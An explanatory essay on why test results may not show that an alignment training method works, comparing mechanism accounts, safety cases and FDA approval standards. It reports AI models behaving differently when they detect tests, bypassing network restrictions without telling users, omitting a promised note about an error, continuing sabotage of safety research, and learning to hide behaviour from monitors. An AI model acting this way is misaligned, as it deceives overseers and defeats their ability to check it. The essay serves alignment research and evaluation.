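# Judging an AI-Proposed Alignment Training Method by Its Explained Mechanism

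## Why testing the resulting models may not settle whether a method works

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. An alignment training method is a procedure for doing this through training, and consists of data, an objective, and a sequence of training steps. Until recently, people designed all such methods, but AI systems now propose them too. People usually judge whether a proposed method works by how the trained models behave when developers test them.

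A competent system can still be misaligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, uses "misalignment" to mean harm that a system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. One of its examples is an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human checking, so it would pass a test that relies on such checking.

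### What the methods are and how developers judge them

A language model begins as a network that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, mostly in three ways. In fine-tuning on examples, they collect the kind of responses they want and adjust the model to make such responses more probable. In preference optimisation, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses or carries out whole tasks, a reward signal scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers often combine these methods.

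Suppose someone proposes to make a model more honest by fine-tuning it on several thousand transcripts in which an assistant admits its mistakes. To test this, a developer would run the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores. A careful developer would also keep at least one benchmark hidden from the method's designer, to see whether any improvement extends to tasks the designer had not seen.

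Benchmarks only cover situations written in advance, so developers also run behavioural audits, which are more open-ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its published report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes an audit of about 3,200 sessions. An investigator model put Opus 5 into simulated scenarios, and could play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or ignoring explicit constraints. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios.

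All of this is output evidence, meaning evidence about a method from the behaviour of the models it produces. It can expose a bad method quickly, but a pass is harder to interpret. If the model trained on admissions of error still obviously conceals its errors, we can tell without a theory that the method has failed.

### A benchmark is a proxy, and use differs from testing

Honesty is hard to measure directly, so a benchmark measures a proxy, such as how often the model reports a mistake that the testers planted. A model could score well by reporting small mistakes and keeping quiet about serious ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the general problem using two reward signals. Developers have *R*, such as whether human raters judge an answer correct, but they want *R\**, whether the answer is correct, which they can't access directly.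 If a model can predict where the two signals differ, training on *R* may teach it to exploit the difference, much as a student might learn to write what a less able teacher will mark as right. The same post describes current measurements of alignment as "relatively surface-level".

Better detection of bad behaviour does not solve this problem if developers then train on the detector. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal, because the system could learn to hide the behaviour that the monitor looks for. The test score would improve whether the system stopped the behaviour or learned to hide it.

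Even a faithful measure covers only the situations where someone applies it. In a December 2026 statement quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI said it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test". Some important behavior is also rare. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one, the model used a command-line tool to fetch a web page despite instructions that ruled this out, and did not tell the user.

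A test can easily miss behaviour at that rate. If something happens once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 3,200 uses has about a 73% chance of containing no instance of it. In ten million uses, it will happen about a thousand times. Auditors improve their chances of finding it by picking situations that invite misbehaviour, as Anthropic did with its scenarios, instead of sampling at random. But then they have to guess correctly which situations those are.

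### Evaluation awareness

A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

To measure how well models recognize tests, Li and colleagues had twelve models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's result is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that cannot tell the difference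 when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The figures don't show whether models act on the difference.

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI drew on in December 2026, addresses that question more directly. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), from the news site Infobae, describes how they compared six models' behaviour on a safety test, which checks whether a model respects warnings, with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

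Surprisingly, all six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their performance seems to have depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it tested respect for warnings, but in 22.8% of attempts where they inferred that it tested resistance to malicious instructions, which calls for roughly the opposite response. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, if tests can understate performance as well as overstate it, which is the more familiar error, a developer cannot correct for this by lowering every score a little.

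A cruder experiment isolates the effect better, because it changes only one line of the prompt and so does not depend on matching different tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) used a honeypot (a test environment that tempts a model to cheat) and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows only how a model behaves when told it is in a test, not when it works that out for itself.

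Training can raise evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. A training method may therefore affect the reliability of the tests used to judge it.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards show no steady trend in how often models mention that they may be being tested. The Opus 4.8 card noted some concerning hints of test awareness, with only modest effects on behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models. The rate was lower again in Opus 5, for reasons Anthropic could not identify. These mentions are also a poor guide to what a model can detect. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs, after the institute had worked to make the environments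 more realistic. But when asked to tell real deployment data from a synthetic copy, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has therefore begun to use a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. A judge then rates how strongly those phrases tie a sense of being tested to something the model does. In one task, auditing expenses, Opus 5 double-counted a receipt and left out a note about it that it had said in its visible reasoning it would include. At the same points, the tool produced phrases about a grader who probably would not care, although the prompt never mentioned a grader. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the latest figures, from the November card for Mythos 5.2. The readouts linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against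 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. This leaves readers of the card knowing that many results may be off, with no way to adjust them.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third party declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said it was being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

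### The circle

Each of these problems has partial remedies, such as better proxies, more varied scenarios and more realistic environments. They also combine into a problem about the reasoning itself, which goes like this:

1. Developers trust the method because the models it produces pass the tests.
2. They trust a pass because they take the tests to separate aligned models from models that merely pass.
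3. They can confirm that separation only on models whose alignment they have established in some other way.
4. For a new kind of model nobody has done so, since establishing it was the purpose of the tests. The developers have to assume the separation, and with it most of what they wanted to show.

Bayes' rule makes the missing quantity visible:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = prior odds(aligned) × P(pass if aligned) ÷ P(pass if misaligned)

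Suppose a model is as likely to be aligned as misaligned before testing, and aligned models pass 95% of the time. If misaligned models pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 50% to about 90%. If they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it to only about 51%. More passes would not show which case holds, because a test that misaligned models usually pass will produce many passes whether or not the models are aligned.

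Checking the tests need not be circular for models already in use. Developers can deliberately train a model with a known flaw and see whether their tests catch it, or compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This calibrates the tests on existing models, but applying the result to the next model requires assuming that it is similar enough. Shah and colleagues openly make such an assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They assume that there will be no large sudden jumps in capability, and argue that this allows developers to test their approach as they go and catch mistaken assumptions.

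That seems fair for a somewhat larger model trained in the old way. It seems less fair for a new training method, which may alter the dispositions on which the calibration depended. Small steps can also bring large changes. Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the added line in peralice's experiment, while Fable 5.2 responded strongly. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that an environment realistic for one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Where a single failure could be severe, releasing the model to see what happens is not an acceptable way to calibrate.

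Passing tests is weaker evidence when the method comes from an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes methods, runs them and reports the results, because such an agent can try many candidates and keep whichever scores best. If it tries 500 methods that don't work, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is above 99%. A held-out benchmark can catch some of these false passes, but it gives little protection against a weakness that all the tests share, such as being recognisable as tests.

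AI systems may also have helped to build or run the tests. In the audit of Opus 5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos models acted as investigators and Mythos 5 as the judge. People wrote most of the scenarios and the UK institute ran separate tests, so the audit did not rely only on these models. But if models from one family share blind spots, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same would apply to test results if a single automated researcher produced both the method and its tests.

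The main evidence that the automated researcher is itself trustworthy also comes from testing. The UK institute checks whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, it gives the model a partly finished task in which sabotage has already begun. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, and Mythos 5 in 13.6%. The institute reports that every model it tested can distinguish these evaluations from deployment when asked, so it cannot be confident that good results represent behaviour in deployment. A developer who accepts a method because a well-tested AI proposed it is therefore still relying on tests that may not predict behaviour in deployment.

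A human inventor usually has some reason to expect a method to work, and colleagues can challenge that reason separately from the scores. An automated researcher may supply only the scores. In its list of research directions, Anthropic says it would like to check whether a model arrives at benign outputs "for the right reason", and one can also ask whether a method scores well for the right reason. For training on the transcripts of admitted mistakes, this would mean showing that it changed how the model handles its own errors in general, including errors that testers didn't plant. A checkable explanation of why a method works might provide evidence that doesn't depend on those scores.

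## What counts as an account of why a method works

Language models tend to agree with their users. If a user mentions believing a false claim and then asks whether it is true, a model may say yes, even though it would say no to a user who expressed no view. Suppose an automated researcher proposes a training method to stop this. It writes several thousand questions in a fixed format: a user states an opinion about a factual claim, asks whether the claim is true, and offers two answers. A coin toss decides whether the user is right or wrong, so the opinion carries no information about the truth. The researcher then fine-tunes a model to give the true answer each time. Before training, the model sided with mistaken users on 60% of benchmark questions, and afterwards on 5% (both figures are made up).

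One explanation, account A, is that the model has stopped using the user's opinion as a cue, which would make it less flattering. Another, account B, is that the model has learned to recognise this question format and ignores opinions only when it meets that format, so it would do well on the benchmark but flatter people as much as ever. We need to write out both accounts properly before we can see how to tell which is true.

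### Mechanisms, links and scope conditions

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. One of their examples is a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. The organisation matters too, because the same molecules in the wrong place would not transmit the signal.

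In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2012), Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson define a mechanism for a phenomenon more loosely, as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition seems to suit AI training better, because a developer may train a large model only once, and nobody can then observe whether the same start regularly leads to the same finish.

A mechanism account of an alignment training method is a claim about a mechanism in this sense, running from the training procedure to the model's behaviour in use. It has at least four links:

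1. **Signal.** The procedure rewards some ways of responding over others.
2. **Internal change.** This signal alters the model's internal computation in a particular way.
3. **Behaviour.** The altered computation produces the behaviour that developers see in tests.
4. **Persistence.** The behaviour continues once people use the model.

Each link can be true or false on its own. The signal and the internal change occur during training, when an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network. Behaviour and persistence concern the finished network as it responds to people. A developer may know exactly what training rewarded and still have little idea what the network now computes.

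Links also depend on circumstances, or scope conditions. In the flattery example, a model that always copies the user's opinion scores about 50% on the training questions, and so does a model that always contradicts the user. A model that answers from its own knowledge might score 95%, so training favours knowledge over both shortcuts. (If the user had always been wrong, contradicting the user would have scored 100%, and the method might have trained the model to do that.) But knowledge has this advantage only on claims the model can already judge. On more obscure claims, the model's own answers also score about 50%, and training can teach it only to guess or to memorise the answer key. One scope condition on the signal is therefore that the model already knows most of the answers.

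Whether the effect persists also depends on later training. If the developer goes on to train the model on users' ratings, and users rate answers that agree with them higher, the flattery could come back even if account A was true to begin with.

### Two accounts of one result

Here are the two accounts of the flattery result, link by link:

| Link | Account A: the model stops using the opinion | Account B: the model recognises the format |
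|---|---|---|
| Signal | Copying the user scores 50%, so training penalises it | The same |
| Internal change | Training weakens whatever carries the user's opinion into the answer, in every context | Training leaves this influence in place, but adds a detector for the question format that switches it off |
| Behaviour | The model answers from its own knowledge | The model answers from its own knowledge when the detector responds |
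| Persistence | Users express opinions in many ways, and none of them has much effect on the answer | Ordinary conversations rarely look like the training questions, so the flattery returns |

Account B is consistent with the training data, though it may sound contrived. Every training question had the same format, so a change limited to that format gets the same score as a general one. In a similar case from reinforcement learning, Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. During training, going for the coin and going right had earned the same score.

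The two accounts of the flattery result lead to these expectations:

| Situation | If account A is true | If account B is true |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on new topics, in the training format | The model rarely sides with a mistaken user | The model rarely sides with a mistaken user |
| The user mentions a mistaken belief in passing while asking for help with something else | The model rarely goes along with it | The model goes along with it as often as before training |
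| The model gives a correct answer, and the user insists that it is wrong | The model usually keeps to its answer | The model gives way as often as before training |

A low rate of flattery on the benchmark is equally likely under both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change this, and neither does hiding the benchmark from the automated researcher if the hidden questions have the same format.

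Training might also greatly reduce the influence of opinions in questions like the training ones, and reduce it a little everywhere else. Then neither account would be quite right, and the developer would want to know how quickly the effect fades as conversations become less like the training questions.

### How it could work and how it does work

Both accounts describe ways the method could have produced its result. Craver's *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006) distinguishes such "how-possibly" models, which describe parts and activities that would produce a phenomenon if they existed, from "how-actually" models, which describe those that do produce it. A how-possibly model may be as detailed and plausible as the true one, so evidence is needed to tell them apart.

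This distinction matters when the explanation comes from an AI system, because language models can write a plausible how-possibly story for almost any result. If the flattery score had gone up, an automated researcher could have explained that too, perhaps by suggesting that the many stated opinions in the training data had made the model more responsive to them.

An account may also be what Machamer, Darden and Craver call a "sketch", a description of a mechanism with stages that nobody can yet fill in. "Training on these questions makes the model care more about truth than approval" is a sketch at best, because it goes from the training signal to the behaviour with only a phrase in place of the internal change. A sketch is still useful if its author says what is missing, because others then know what to look for.

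### Training stories

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a format for this kind of reasoning in *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021). He calls it a training story. Its author describes how they think training will go and what sort of model it will yield, in enough mechanistic detail to work out how that model would behave outside its training. The story has two halves, a training goal and a training rationale, and each half has two components:

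- The *specification* of the goal describes, mechanistically, the model that the developer wants. In the flattery example, this is a model in which the user's opinion has no influence on factual answers.
- The *desirability* of the goal is the reason why a model of that description would be safe and do its job well. This has to hold for every model that fits the description, which is a demanding standard. A model that ignores the user's opinion but misstates facts for some other reason also fits the description above.
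- The *constraints* in the rationale are the conditions that any trained model must meet, such as fitting the training data, with an argument that the desired model can meet them.
- The *nudges* in the rationale are reasons to expect training to produce the desired model and not some other model that meets the same constraints.

Accounts A and B both satisfy the constraints, so the dispute is about which one the nudges favor. Someone could argue for A because weakening one influence everywhere is simpler than building a detector, or for B because it disturbs less of what the model already does. Neither argument seems strong on intuition alone, and it would be better to change the training. If the automated researcher had varied the format widely, a format detector would have needed to cover many more formats, and the general change would have become more likely.

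Hubinger then asks whether each half is aligned and whether it is competitive. The goal is aligned if all models that meet it would be good for the world, and competitive if they would be capable enough that less careful developers don't overtake them. The rationale is aligned if the training would produce such a model, and competitive if developers can afford to carry it out. Competitiveness affects whether anyone will use a method, but an account of the method's mechanism can be true even if the method is far too expensive.

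Hubinger's introductory example is an image classifier trained to recognise cats. The hope is that the model relies on the kind of visual cues that people use, but a very different model, an agent whose ultimate aim is to classify cats, could give the same labels. The example also shows the benefit of committing to details. This account of the model specified the kind of cues it would use, so the later finding that such networks often use cues quite unlike human ones showed that the account was partly false.

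The format can expose gaps in a proposal before anyone runs it. For example, a proposal might train AI systems in environments that reward cooperation, in the hope that they become cooperative. The behaviour this should encourage is easy to describe, but it is much harder to specify an internal algorithm that would keep a system cooperative when cooperation is no longer rewarded. Without such an algorithm, there is no goal against which to judge the training.

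Hubinger also wants developers to ask what happens if the rationale is slightly wrong. If the method against flattery generalises only halfway, some users will hear more agreement than they should, but the same failure in a method for preventing sabotage could be disastrous. The same uncertainty about a link may therefore be acceptable for the flattery method but not for the sabotage method.

A training story is a plan that its author ideally writes before training. An automated researcher that finds a method by trial and error may have no such plan, and then has to work out a mechanism account after seeing the scores. The two are otherwise similar, because the training story's rationale covers the signal and the internal change, and its explanation of why the goal is desirable covers much of what the mechanism account puts under behaviour and persistence.

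One way to become confident that a rationale is right is to study the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger worries that a developer who relies on this alone has to get everything right before training starts, with no way to verify during training that the intended model is emerging. Tools that inspect the model can provide that feedback. In a later discussion, he called inspecting a model's cognition "probably the only way we can plausibly get high levels of confidence" in a training process.

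This is a judgement about what is likely to work, and Hubinger hedges it accordingly. The flattery example gives it some support, because A and B differ in the internal change, and a developer can't try every conversation. But "high levels of confidence" is a high bar. For flattery, where single failures do limited damage, trying the model in a wide variety of ordinary conversations might be enough. Inspection also has the same weakness as monitors used as a training signal, since a model trained against the inspection tools may learn to fool them.

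### Recipes and self-reports

Automated researchers can easily supply things that look like mechanism accounts. One is a recipe, which lists the data, the objective, the number of training steps and other settings. A good recipe lets someone else repeat the work, which can expose a fluke or a coding error. But a second team that follows it and gets 5% on the same benchmark has learned nothing about whether A or B is true, because the recipe would have given 5% either way.

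Another is the trained model's own report of its reasoning. If asked why it disagreed with a user, the model might reply that it considered the evidence and found the claim false, but a model of either kind could give this reply. The report is also itself a product of the training being examined, and it may be inaccurate, as Opus 5's visible reasoning was in Anthropic's expenses task. Even an accurate report would explain only how the model reached one answer, not how training produced that way of answering or whether the model will answer the same way elsewhere.

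### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers first specify the system, the setting and the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They would then justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, and argue that no part, alone or combined with others, is likely to cause such an outcome. One possible standard is a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% during the deployment period.

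A safety case can succeed without an account of why the training method works. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A developer who can show that a model is too weak to do serious harm doesn't need to explain why its training worked.

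In an argument from trustworthiness, developers claim that the model behaved well wherever they could test it reliably, and that it will continue to do so in deployment. Clymer and colleagues see two main threats to the second claim: conditions may differ from those in the tests, or the model may misbehave catastrophically on inputs so rare that testing missed them. Account B is an example of the first threat. Good evidence for account A would answer that worry, and so could form one part of a safety case. For very capable systems, developers would also have to show either that the model isn't deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that it believes its own actions are harmless. Clymer and colleagues think that showing either will probably require fundamental advances in research.

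A true account of a method's mechanism can also show that the safety case fails. If researchers established every link of account B, they would understand the method very well and would know not to rely on it.

AI companies have begun to use the term "safety case". In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover this stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

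Parts of the guidelines concern mechanism. OpenAI wants to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, which concerns the training signal, and to look for the root causes of misalignment incidents. But a company could complete many of the items that the blogger thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, such as containment, monitoring and approval by senior leaders, without knowing how training changed the model. thezvi thinks the list is a good one to aspire to, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

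By November, the new processes OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) included safety cases. OpenAI also explained that it relies heavily on isolating its models during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a control argument. Relying on isolation seems reasonable when nobody has a well-supported account of why the alignment training works, but it becomes harder to sustain as models get wider access.

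### Sampling the training process

Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, also proposed testing the program that produces aligned models rather than the individual models, in a talk called *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025). The developer would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and written test for failure, and run the whole training process separately in each. A test might check whether the AI took control or helped someone do great harm. Because the environments are simulated, the developer could let events run to their end, which would be unacceptable in reality.

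The attraction is a statistical guarantee. Kalai did not go into the details of the theorem, but a simple version is easy to work out. If the process fails in a fraction ε of environments, the chance that it fails in none of *n* independently chosen ones is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure would be fairly good evidence that the process fails less than 1% of the time. The same confidence for a failure rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs, each training a model from its own data. Kalai acknowledges that the approach would be expensive.

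The guarantee also applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution. Kalai points out that we care about the real world, so the developer has to design a distribution from which the real world could plausibly have come. He argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than one detailed simulation that may be wrong, which seems right. In the flattery example, simulated users who chat in ordinary ways would soon reveal account B, but 3,000 runs would reveal nothing if the simulated users all wrote in the training format.

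Kalai's method would therefore produce better output evidence, but a developer would learn only how often the process fails across the sampled environments, not why. The developer would then have little basis for judging an environment unlike any of them. A mechanism account could help in choosing which environments to sample. For example, someone who has thought of account B knows to vary how users express their opinions.

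### What makes an account checkable

An account adds to the test scores only if other people can find out whether it is wrong. Its author must first state the links separately, so that an assessor can examine each one and locate any failure. If the training questions turn out to favour copying the user, for example, the fault is in the data. If the signal is right but the internal change is too narrow, the developer might need more varied formats.

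Separating the links also makes it harder to overrate the whole explanation. If each of the four links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Each added link is another claim that can be false, even though readers may well find a long, detailed explanation more convincing than a short one.

The outside assessment of OpenAI that began in November 2026 shows how a broad claim can be divided into separate questions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the evaluator Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The assessors could find a bad incentive in training even if no model has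 yet acted on it. Answers to these questions would still not explain the mechanism, because none of them would describe what the training changed inside the model.

The author must also derive predictions that could fail, preferably before anyone runs the tests. The most useful predictions are those that differ between rival accounts, such as how the model responds when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong. Experiments can test these predictions directly, and researchers can inspect the model's internals for the format detector that account B requires. An account that fits every possible result, like the story about caring more for truth than approval, cannot be tested.

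Someone has to think of the rival accounts first, and whoever proposed account A has little incentive to come up with account B. Clymer and colleagues cite a similar concern from safety engineering, that safety arguments often omit important threats and evaluators may not notice the gaps. They recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", to be read alongside the safety case. Likewise, an independent team could take the same recipe and scores and try to describe the most plausible mechanism by which the method would fail in use.

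A checkable account need not describe every connection in the network. Machamer, Darden and Craver observe that explanations in any science stop at entities and activities that the field accepts as basic for its purposes. Hubinger advises describing the desired model in terms of things researchers know how to look for and can check piece by piece. For account A, it might be enough to identify where the model represents the user's opinion and show that its answers no longer depend on that representation.

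Finally, the author has to state the account's scope in advance. Suppose the trained model tells a user that a mediocre essay is brilliant. A defender of account A could reply that the account covers only factual claims whose truth the model knows, and that the quality of an essay is a matter of judgement. This reply is fair if the account stated that limit from the start. If the defender adds the limit only after seeing the essay, they could excuse any failure the same way.

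## How drug regulators weigh mechanism alongside trials

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. A company that wants to sell a drug usually has both results from patients and an explanation of how the drug works, and the regulator has to decide how much the explanation should count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) always requires evidence that patients benefit. It doesn't require a known mechanism, but good evidence about mechanism can reduce the number of trials a company has to run.

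### The legal standard

Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, as well as to show that it is safe. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), an FDA draft guidance for drug companies, explains that this evidence must consist of adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims.

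A controlled investigation compares treated patients with an estimate of what would have happened to them without the treatment. Randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo gives the most reliable estimate. The FDA has generally read the law as requiring two controlled investigations, each convincing on its own. In 1997, Congress confirmed that one can be enough if the agency judges that "confirmatory evidence" supports it sufficiently.

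This standard doesn't require anyone to know why a drug works. The FDA approved levetiracetam (Keppra) for epilepsy in 1999, after it reduced seizures in placebo-controlled trials. More than four years later, researchers found that the drug binds to SV2A, a protein on the small sacs from which nerve cells release their transmitters. The prescribing information now lists this binding as a possible part of the explanation, but still describes the precise mechanism as unknown. The counterpart in AI would be accepting a training method on output evidence alone.

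### When mechanism can support a single trial

Confirmatory evidence can be mechanistic. The FDA's 2023 guidance sets two conditions for using such evidence. Scientists must understand the biology of the disease well, and the company must show that the drug acts directly on the main driver or drivers of the disease through a clear mechanism. The evidence can come from patients, for example from blood measurements of a substance the drug should change, or from cells in a laboratory.

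The easiest cases are diseases with a single cause. People with mucopolysaccharidosis type I lack an enzyme that breaks down certain large sugar molecules, so these molecules build up in their tissues. The drug laronidase replaces the enzyme. If measurements show that it corrects the deficiency in the affected tissues, and one good trial shows that patients improve, each finding makes the other more believable. Another of the FDA's examples is a drug that binds a harmful excess of iron, potassium or phosphate. Other research has already established what the excess does to people, so the company makes the mechanistic part of its case by showing that the drug binds a meaningful share of it.

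The FDA also says that mechanistic data may fall short when a drug affects several pathways and nobody knows which matters, or when a disease has several causes and the drug acts on only one. Companies must submit all the relevant data they have, including results that count against the drug, so they can't submit only the laboratory findings that fit their explanation.

Mechanistic evidence could partly substitute for a second trial. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the drugs that reach large trials work, that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, and that a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time. After one successful trial, the probability that the drug works is 80%. After two, it is above 99%. But if mechanistic evidence had already raised the starting probability from 10% to 50%, one successful trial would raise it to about 97%. For most diseases, mechanistic evidence probably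 doesn't justify that much confidence.

In June 2026, the FDA proposed relaxing its preference for two trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the revised draft, describes two ways for a company to rely on one trial. The company can support the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from related controlled trials, such as trials of similar drugs. Or it can run a trial so persuasive that the early-phase results that justified running it may be enough support. Mechanism matters for the first option because it helps decide which trials count as related. If two drugs act in the same way, a success for one is evidence about the other, so mechanism makes existing trials relevant to more drugs but doesn't replace them.

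### A treatment for one infant

Some diseases are too rare for the usual kind of trial. KJ, a baby treated in Philadelphia in 2025, had a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver lacks an enzyme needed to clear ammonia from the body. An estimated half of affected infants die in early infancy. His doctors and their collaborators made a gene editor for him alone, designed to correct a single wrong letter in his DNA, and used tiny fat particles to carry it to his liver.

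Kiran Musunuru and colleagues described the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2025. In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ could eat more protein, which the body partly turns into ammonia, while his doctors halved the dose of a drug that removes excess nitrogen. He had no serious adverse events, though Musunuru and colleagues said longer follow-up was needed.

It is hard to learn much from one patient. If half of untreated infants survive, KJ's survival is only weak evidence that the editor worked. The changes in his diet and medication are better evidence, because they followed the treatment and are what we would expect if it had partly restored the enzyme. The team did not biopsy his liver, which would have been risky in an infant, so they had to infer the editing from these effects.

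On 13 November 2025, Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, used the case in the same journal to illustrate a proposed "plausible mechanism pathway", according to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*. The FDA followed this in February 2026 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*.

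### The Plausible Mechanism Framework

The framework covers therapies that target the root cause of a disease, typically a genetic variant. The disease must be severely debilitating or life-threatening, and must affect so few people that a randomised trial usually isn't feasible. The draft mostly discusses gene editing and antisense oligonucleotides, short synthetic strands that bind to a patient's RNA and change how cells use a gene.

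Before treatment starts, the company should provide evidence that the variant it targets plays a causal role in the disease. It should also show that the variant is unique to the patient or patients, and explain why it can't run a randomised trial.

The company then has to confirm target engagement, meaning that the therapy reached and changed what it was designed to act on. For a gene editor, researchers first edit cells that carry the relevant DNA sequence, then sequence the DNA to measure what percentage of copies have the intended change and to check for edits in the wrong places. In patients, they can measure the RNA or protein that the gene produces. Some proteins in the brain and spinal cord are hard to measure, but the FDA still asks companies to use whatever methods are available, and calls such biomarkers "likely essential".

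A company that has convincingly shown target engagement must still show that patients do better, for example that their symptoms improve, their decline slows or stops, or they have fewer serious episodes. To attribute this to the therapy, the company needs to know the disease's natural history, which is its usual course without treatment. The FDA also recommends observing patients before treatment and choosing the outcomes and method of analysis in advance. General knowledge of the disease may be a good enough comparison if an improvement is dramatic, fast and unlikely to have happened by itself. For a disease that progresses slowly, the company will probably need robust data on untreated patients.

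The FDA's approval standard is still substantial evidence of effectiveness, which it expects to come from one adequate and well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence, which can include target engagement. The change is mainly in the study, which may compare a few patients with their own earlier condition and with the known course of the disease, instead of with a randomised control group. Because few patients will have received the therapy before approval, the FDA also expects to require more safety data afterwards.

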